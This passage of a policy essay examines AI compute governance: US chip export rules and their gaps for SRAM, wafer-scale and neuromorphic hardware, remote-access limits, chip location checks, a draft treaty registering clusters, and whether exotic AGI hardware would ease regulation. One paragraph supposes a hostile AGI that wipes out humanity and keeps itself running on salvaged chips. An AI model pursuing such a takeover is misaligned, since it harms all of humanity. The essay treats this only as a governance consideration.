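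This rule did not stop sales of the H20 because it exempts HBM already in the same package as a processor. The rationale is that the limits on processors cover the combined chip, but those limits measured only arithmetic speed and chip area. A Chinese company could therefore buy 96 GB of HBM attached to an H20, but not the same memory by itself.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. A few months later it agreed to allow sales again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added memory bandwidth to the published test for processors. Officials normally refuse to license advanced chips for China, but since January 2026 they have considered applications case by case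 for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, while the B200 exceeds both limits. The rule is therefore much more permissive than the one that led to the H20, but a manufacturer can no longer make up for slow arithmetic with unlimited DRAM bandwidth. Exporters must also state the interconnect bandwidth, though the policy doesn't limit it. An independent American laboratory checks samples of each shipment against the stated figures. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP shipped to American customers.

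### Wafers, neuromorphic chips and gaming cards

The bandwidth test counts only data that travels between a processor and DRAM, so it excludes the SRAM in Groq and Cerebras chips. At the speeds quoted earlier, a Groq 3 chip performs about 1,250 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, its TPP is about 10,000, less than half the limit. It reads its SRAM at 156 TB/s, 24 times the limit for DRAM, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero. The chip would therefore pass both numerical tests, even though it is much faster than an H200 at the task the bandwidth limit was meant to slow. It still would not qualify for the easier review, which the Bureau limited to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

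A Cerebras wafer would exceed the TPP limit. Each wafer in a CS-4 would have a TPP of about 400,000 even at a tenth of the speed that Cerebras quotes, a reduction that allows for operations the chip skips. Limits on HBM would not stop anyone from making such a wafer, because it uses no HBM. It is unclear whether those limits would apply to high-bandwidth flash, because the Bureau defined HBM in terms of DRAM.

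The rules would not cover most neuromorphic chips. SpiNNaker2 performs at most about 6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 50. The processor test applies to each chip separately, so an exporter could sell 35,000 of them without reaching any of the test's limits. A separate, broader rule for chip factories presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the evidence shows otherwise. That rule applies only to processes of 16 nm or below, so it does not cover SpiNNaker2, which is made on a 22 nm process.

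Gaming cards can exceed the limits too. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China. Buyers can also pool cards that are below the limits. The 2022 rules also restrict parts for supercomputers, which they define as machines that reach 100 quadrillion 64-bit FLOP/s, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit FLOP/s, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a large hall. Even a faster machine would not count if it were spread across a country.

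### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau announced controls on this practice, effective 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

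Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over four months. The limit therefore restricts frontier training but still allows a good model to be trained.

The Bureau counts the chips in "linked data centres" together if the centres share resources and balance work as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster expects companies to question how this would work in practice. A customer who rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites could train across them with a method such as DiLoCo, which needs the sites to exchange updates only occasionally. Whether the sites would then count as linked might depend on how much their owners knew. The limit covers only chips that the export rules already restrict, so wafers would count but most neuromorphic chips would not.

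The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights. This leaves American controls even more dependent on hardware. The January 2026 policy does limit where weights can go, but only if they were trained on chips exported under its terms.

### Checking where a chip is

Export limits work only if chips stay where the licence allows. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as the options in the draft.

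One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because networks often add delays.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia has publicly objected to building remote controls into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

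The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence act. Congress was still considering limits on chip sales in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

A location check would suit wafer-scale machines well, because they are few and expensive. It would help much less against training spread across many sites, since every chip could be at its licensed location while its owner used it in a forbidden run. The requirement would apply to neuromorphic chips only if they counted as advanced AI chips.

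### A treaty that registers every cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could retrain existing models using up to 10²³ FLOP.

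| Training run | FLOP | EU threshold | California threshold | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | above | above | banned |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | below | below | banned |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | below | below | needs approval |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | below | below | needs approval |
| Orion-100B test | 7 × 10²⁰ | below | below | allowed |

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into a declared site. It would register the chips' location, number, type and connections, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

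Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 50% of their 8-bit speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Eight hidden groups of this size could reach 10²⁴ in three months if they worked together without losing efficiency. The treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over a network. Scher and colleagues also set a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, to make scattered training harder.

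Each participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because the minimum for taking part was eight B200s, which have the computing power of 18 H100s and 1,536 GB of memory. The home computers that trained Pluralis-8B were individually far below the limits, but together they would probably have counted as a single cluster. That would be hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to find machines belonging to 330 contributors.

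A single CS-4 would exceed the treaty's limit on arithmetic even at a tenth of its quoted speed, although its memory is only about a tenth of what the treaty allows. Whether neuromorphic machines exceed the arithmetic limit depends on how inspectors count operations. Intel advertises 20 quadrillion operations per second for Hala Point, which gives a TPP of 160,000 at 8 bits. The treaty's limit is 253,184, so one Hala Point would be legal outside a declared site, but two linked together would not. If inspectors counted only the operations the machine performs, an owner could link about 35 before reaching the memory limit.

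The 16-chip threshold would not stop someone from running an AGI if the smaller brain-based estimates of its hardware needs are right. Two H100s provide more than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and could hold the 100 GB that Byrnes gives as an upper limit on what a person knows. But if an AGI needed one byte for every synapse, it would need 78 times the memory allowed.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. It would also give states new powers to monitor researchers and computers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

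The treaty is also designed to stop training before dangerous models exist. If someone had already trained one, governments would have to control its use as well, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive measures. Models have become much more capable since the draft came out in November 2025, and anyone can download the weights of some strong ones.

Better algorithms are the greatest threat to the limits. Scher and colleagues expect that if research continued at its usual pace, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. They therefore propose banning research that would make general AI more capable, including work on alternatives to deep learning that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Such alternatives might need far less computing power, and Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would fail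 if one succeeded.

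## Would regulation be easier if AGI needed special machines?

Governments could control AGI more easily if it needed a machine that few organisations could make, provided officials recognised the machine in time and the states that owned it accepted limits. Large GPU clusters already give governments much of this advantage. If ordinary computers were enough for AGI, controls on hardware would do very little.

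### The laptop and the reactor

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the forum user lc predicted that strict regulation would follow if an AI company caused a major disaster. A commenter, anonymousaisafety, replied that the regulation's effect would depend on the hardware AGI needed. If anyone could create an AGI at home on a ten-year-old laptop, regulation would be difficult, as banning strong encryption has been. If AGI needed specialised hardware that only very large companies could afford, regulation would be "surprisingly effective", just as it has made new nuclear reactors very hard to build in the United States. The commenter's examples include Google's TPUs and Cerebras's wafers, so the argument is more about cost than about unusual architecture.

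Encryption fits the laptop half of the argument fairly well, although the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and did not ban its use. According to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), the government treated encryption products as munitions, then dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. By then banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption. Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely slowed its spread around the world, but that motivated users got it anyway. Encryption was easy to copy, but the controls also lost political support once it became commercially valuable, and AI companies already have far more money at stake.

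The reactor half is weaker. Since 2000, American companies have cancelled over 30 planned reactors and completed three, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026). The two newest cost about $15,000 per kilowatt, while most 1970s plants cost under $2,000, adjusted for inflation. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase is due to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* treats regulation as the main cause. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, attributes over half of the increase to "soft" factors such as on-site supervision, though safety rules may account for some of that supervision.

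Other countries don't have the same difficulty. China has built more than 50 reactors in 25 years, and AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* cites a fall in its costs from about $5,180 to $1,300 per kilowatt. A government can also relax licensing rules whenever it wants the product enough, and approval is getting easier in the United States. In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, after an 18-month review, although the company still needs a separate licence to operate the plant (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

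Another commenter on lc's post pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by regulating only its own reactors. It could not protect itself this way from an AGI built abroad. Nuclear weapons are therefore a closer precedent than nuclear power. Dozens of countries could have made or acquired them, but Vermeer counts only ten that did, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer thinks similar controls might suit AI that is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Unlike AI, however, uranium gives off detectable radiation and cannot be copied over the internet.

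### Three kinds of machine

| | Exotic machines | Large GPU clusters | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could build AGI | a few firms or states with the design and a suitable factory | large firms and rich states | anyone with the right program |
| What an inspector could see | the factory and its machines, if the inspector knew what to look for | buildings, power use and chip sales | almost nothing |
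| How long the barrier would last | until others copied the machine or made the method work on GPUs | until better methods needed only a small cluster | no hardware barrier |
| Who would gain | the machine's owner and its government | AI and cloud companies, and the countries that control the chip supply | small groups, including reckless ones |

Regulators know GPU clusters best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 possible controls by how ready they are. Authorities can already inspect sites, monitor power use, analyse trade data and have cloud companies cut off customers. They could soon check where chips are by timing their replies, and one estimate puts the cost at under $1 million over several years.

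Proving what a cluster has computed is much harder. Cloud companies can often tell training from inference by the pattern of activity, but they would have to look at the customer's code or data to confirm the details of a run. The H100 has a secure mode that can verify the software on a single chip, but not for a job that runs on many chips. Meters that count a chip's operations, and records that prove how a developer trained a model, still need research. An inspector could find a large cluster and estimate its capacity, but might therefore be unable to show that its owner had broken a limit on training.

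Better methods will gradually weaken this barrier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, in about two to eight years, a training run that now takes 100,000 GPUs would fit on 16, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still repair failures in chip monitoring.

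Hardware limits might slow the erosion, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some innovations require training large models and others need many GPUs just to test. This protection would weaken if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett warns that such systems could speed up progress through inference alone, which most proposed limits allow.

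### Would officials recognise an exotic machine?

Special machines would be easier to regulate at first, because nobody would own any yet. Officials could register each one as it left the factory, instead of searching for millions of chips that companies had already sold.

Regulators would first have to know that the machine mattered. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic hardware poses problems for current rules beyond the difficulty of counting operations. If a chip learns while it works, its weights keep changing, so a system may behave differently a month after an auditor approves it. Its training data are whatever its sensors pick up, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect.

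Kashif and colleagues go too far in calling compute thresholds "inapplicable" to such chips. One of their examples is IBM's NorthPole, but in the test they describe, it ran a conventional language model with 3 billion weights, whose operations anyone could count. Their point about changing weights is stronger, but it would apply equally to an AGI that kept learning on GPUs, so special hardware is not the whole cause of the problem.

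American export controls show how long it can take to adjust a definition. In October 2022 officials listed the kinds of chips they meant to restrict, including GPUs and TPUs, but left out general-purpose processors, according to *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET. They revised the rules a year later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the new definition covered the relevant chips, and that smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Officials already understood these chips, but they might not notice that the rules missed an unfamiliar design until somebody had used it to build an AGI.

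An efficient machine would also be harder to find, since it might not need the large power connections and cooling equipment that reveal a GPU site.

The need for the machine might also be temporary. Suppose an exotic computer could run an AGI 1,000 times as efficiently as GPUs. At the rates Barnett cites, better methods would let GPUs make up that difference in just over six years at the slowest and under two at the fastest. The same methods might improve the exotic machine too, but regulators would lose control once GPUs were good enough to run an AGI, even if they were still far less efficient. Barnett's rates come from today's neural networks, so progress on a different kind of algorithm could be faster or slower.

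### Who would own the rare machines?

If one company had the only machines that could run an AGI, it could decide who used the AGI and at what price. Its government could seize the machines or forbid their export. Having fewer owners would make inspection easier but give each owner more power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that central control over computing power could help established AI firms shut out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it.

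Countries without the machines would have reason to distrust any agreement that stopped them from getting them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Several of them discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one of these works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. If this is right, rivals would be unlikely to accept limits on AGI hardware while only one of them had it.

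A high cost would also exclude companies long before it excluded governments. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test and with help from spies, although American officials had believed they could keep their monopoly for the foreseeable future. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI systems. According to a game-theory study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, very strict controls can backfire by pushing a rival to develop its own technology faster.

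Barnett adds that states might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. If AGI needed a few special machines, such inspections would be simpler, provided both sides wanted them.

Rare machines might have another safety benefit. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes considers whether a hostile AGI could keep running after wiping out humanity. If it could run on a few salvaged chips, it might use one robot to build others from scrap and no longer need people. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, that plan would fail, because the AGI would depend on human industry for power and replacement parts. An AGI that could run only on a very rare machine would depend on people even more.

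### If ordinary machines are enough

Byrnes thinks that if a gaming PC can run an AGI, only extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance could control it. By early 2023, people had reportedly bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, the card in Byrnes's estimate, mostly for gaming PCs. Owners would not have to buy anything suspicious, and their power use would look normal.

Governments could still try to control people's behaviour. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so officials could track them and interview them regularly about their work. Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a model for governing AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from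 embryos he had edited, in violation of Chinese regulations, and other researchers who knew of the work had not stopped it. Norms can prevent most people from doing something dangerous, but with AGI one person who ignores them might be enough to cause serious harm.

Training an AGI might need a large cluster even if running one did not. Byrnes points out that a human brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing up to be a competent 20-year-old engineer as it does in a year of engineering work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested a ratio of several hundred million. If the human ratio applied and a gaming PC could run an AGI at human speed, one PC could train it in 20 years, or 240 PCs could do so in a month if they divided the work perfectly. If Karnofsky's ratio applied, home users could not train one.

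Byrnes doubts that this difference matters much for regulation, because he expects the weights to reach the dark web eventually. Fine-tuning those weights would take far less computation than training from scratch, and he thinks it would be about as risky. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around 1 terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a 1-gigabit connection. Nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. One leak could therefore end any protection that came from special training hardware, unless running the AGI needed a special machine too.

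### Would large AGIs keep small ones in check?

Byrnes considers two reasons why the hardware needed for human-level AGI might not matter. The first is that a larger system will almost certainly remain more capable than a smaller one. If a gaming PC can match a person, a huge cluster can far surpass that person, so responsible organisations with clusters would stay ahead of careless individuals.

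Byrnes replies that whoever has the stronger AGI may not use it to protect everyone else. Governments and scientists have plenty of intelligence and resources, yet they have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Defence may also be harder than attack. Somebody who wants to release a new pandemic needs an AGI good enough to design one, whether or not a better AGI exists elsewhere.

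*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* claims that training very powerful models across many home computers will probably never be feasible. The same distinction makes this less reassuring, because "very powerful" here means compared with the best models of the time. Models trained on home computers could stay far behind the best systems and still reach a fixed level of danger a few years later.

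The other reason is that only the first AGI matters. On this view, it will probably be so inefficient that it barely fits on the largest cluster, and by the time smaller versions appear, people will either be dead or have helpful AGIs to advise them. Byrnes doubts that the first AGI must come from the largest cluster, and thinks the prospect of AGI advisers is no excuse to put off planning for what happens next.

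If the first AGI appeared on a large cluster that governments could see, they would have about a year to prepare before similar models fit on a gaming card. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and a leak or a sudden improvement in efficiency could shorten it.

### Chips already in circulation

If somebody discovered how to build AGI tomorrow, others could quickly run the same algorithm on chips that already exist. People call this stock of computing power a "compute overhang". Some, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, have argued that inventing AGI sooner would be safer because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes replies that if a gaming PC is enough, the world already has far too many suitable machines for inventing AGI sooner to help.

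The size of the overhang depends heavily on how much computing hardware an AGI needs. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 has the computing power of 23 million H100s. If one H100 could run an AGI, that year's chips could run 23 million of them. If each AGI needed 1,250 H100s, roughly the number required to store one byte for every synapse in the brain, the same chips could run about 18,000.

The term also comes up in debates about pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. Limits on training runs could create one, because chips and methods might keep improving in the meantime. A commenter on the forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculates that after a three-year pause, a given sum would buy 64 times as much computing power.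 By the same calculation, equal gains from better algorithms would make the first new run effectively 4,096 times larger.

The hardware estimate in that calculation is much too high. Between 2018 and 2025, the arithmetic performance per dollar of top gaming cards rose only about 2.2-fold. A 64-fold gain from algorithms in three years is more plausible, because it equals fourfold a year, near the bottom of the range Barnett cites. But a pause that also restricted research would reduce that gain. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do more harm than good from the weaker claim that it would help less than people expect. The corrected figures support only the weaker claim. AI Impacts also asks whether a laboratory would catch up after a pause or just resume its old rate of progress, in which case much of the delay would be permanent.

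If AGI needed special machines, there would at first be no stock of existing hardware that could run it. Factories would have to make every machine, which would give regulators time to count them and set conditions on their use. But if researchers later got the same algorithm to run well on GPUs, every existing GPU cluster might immediately be able to run AGI.
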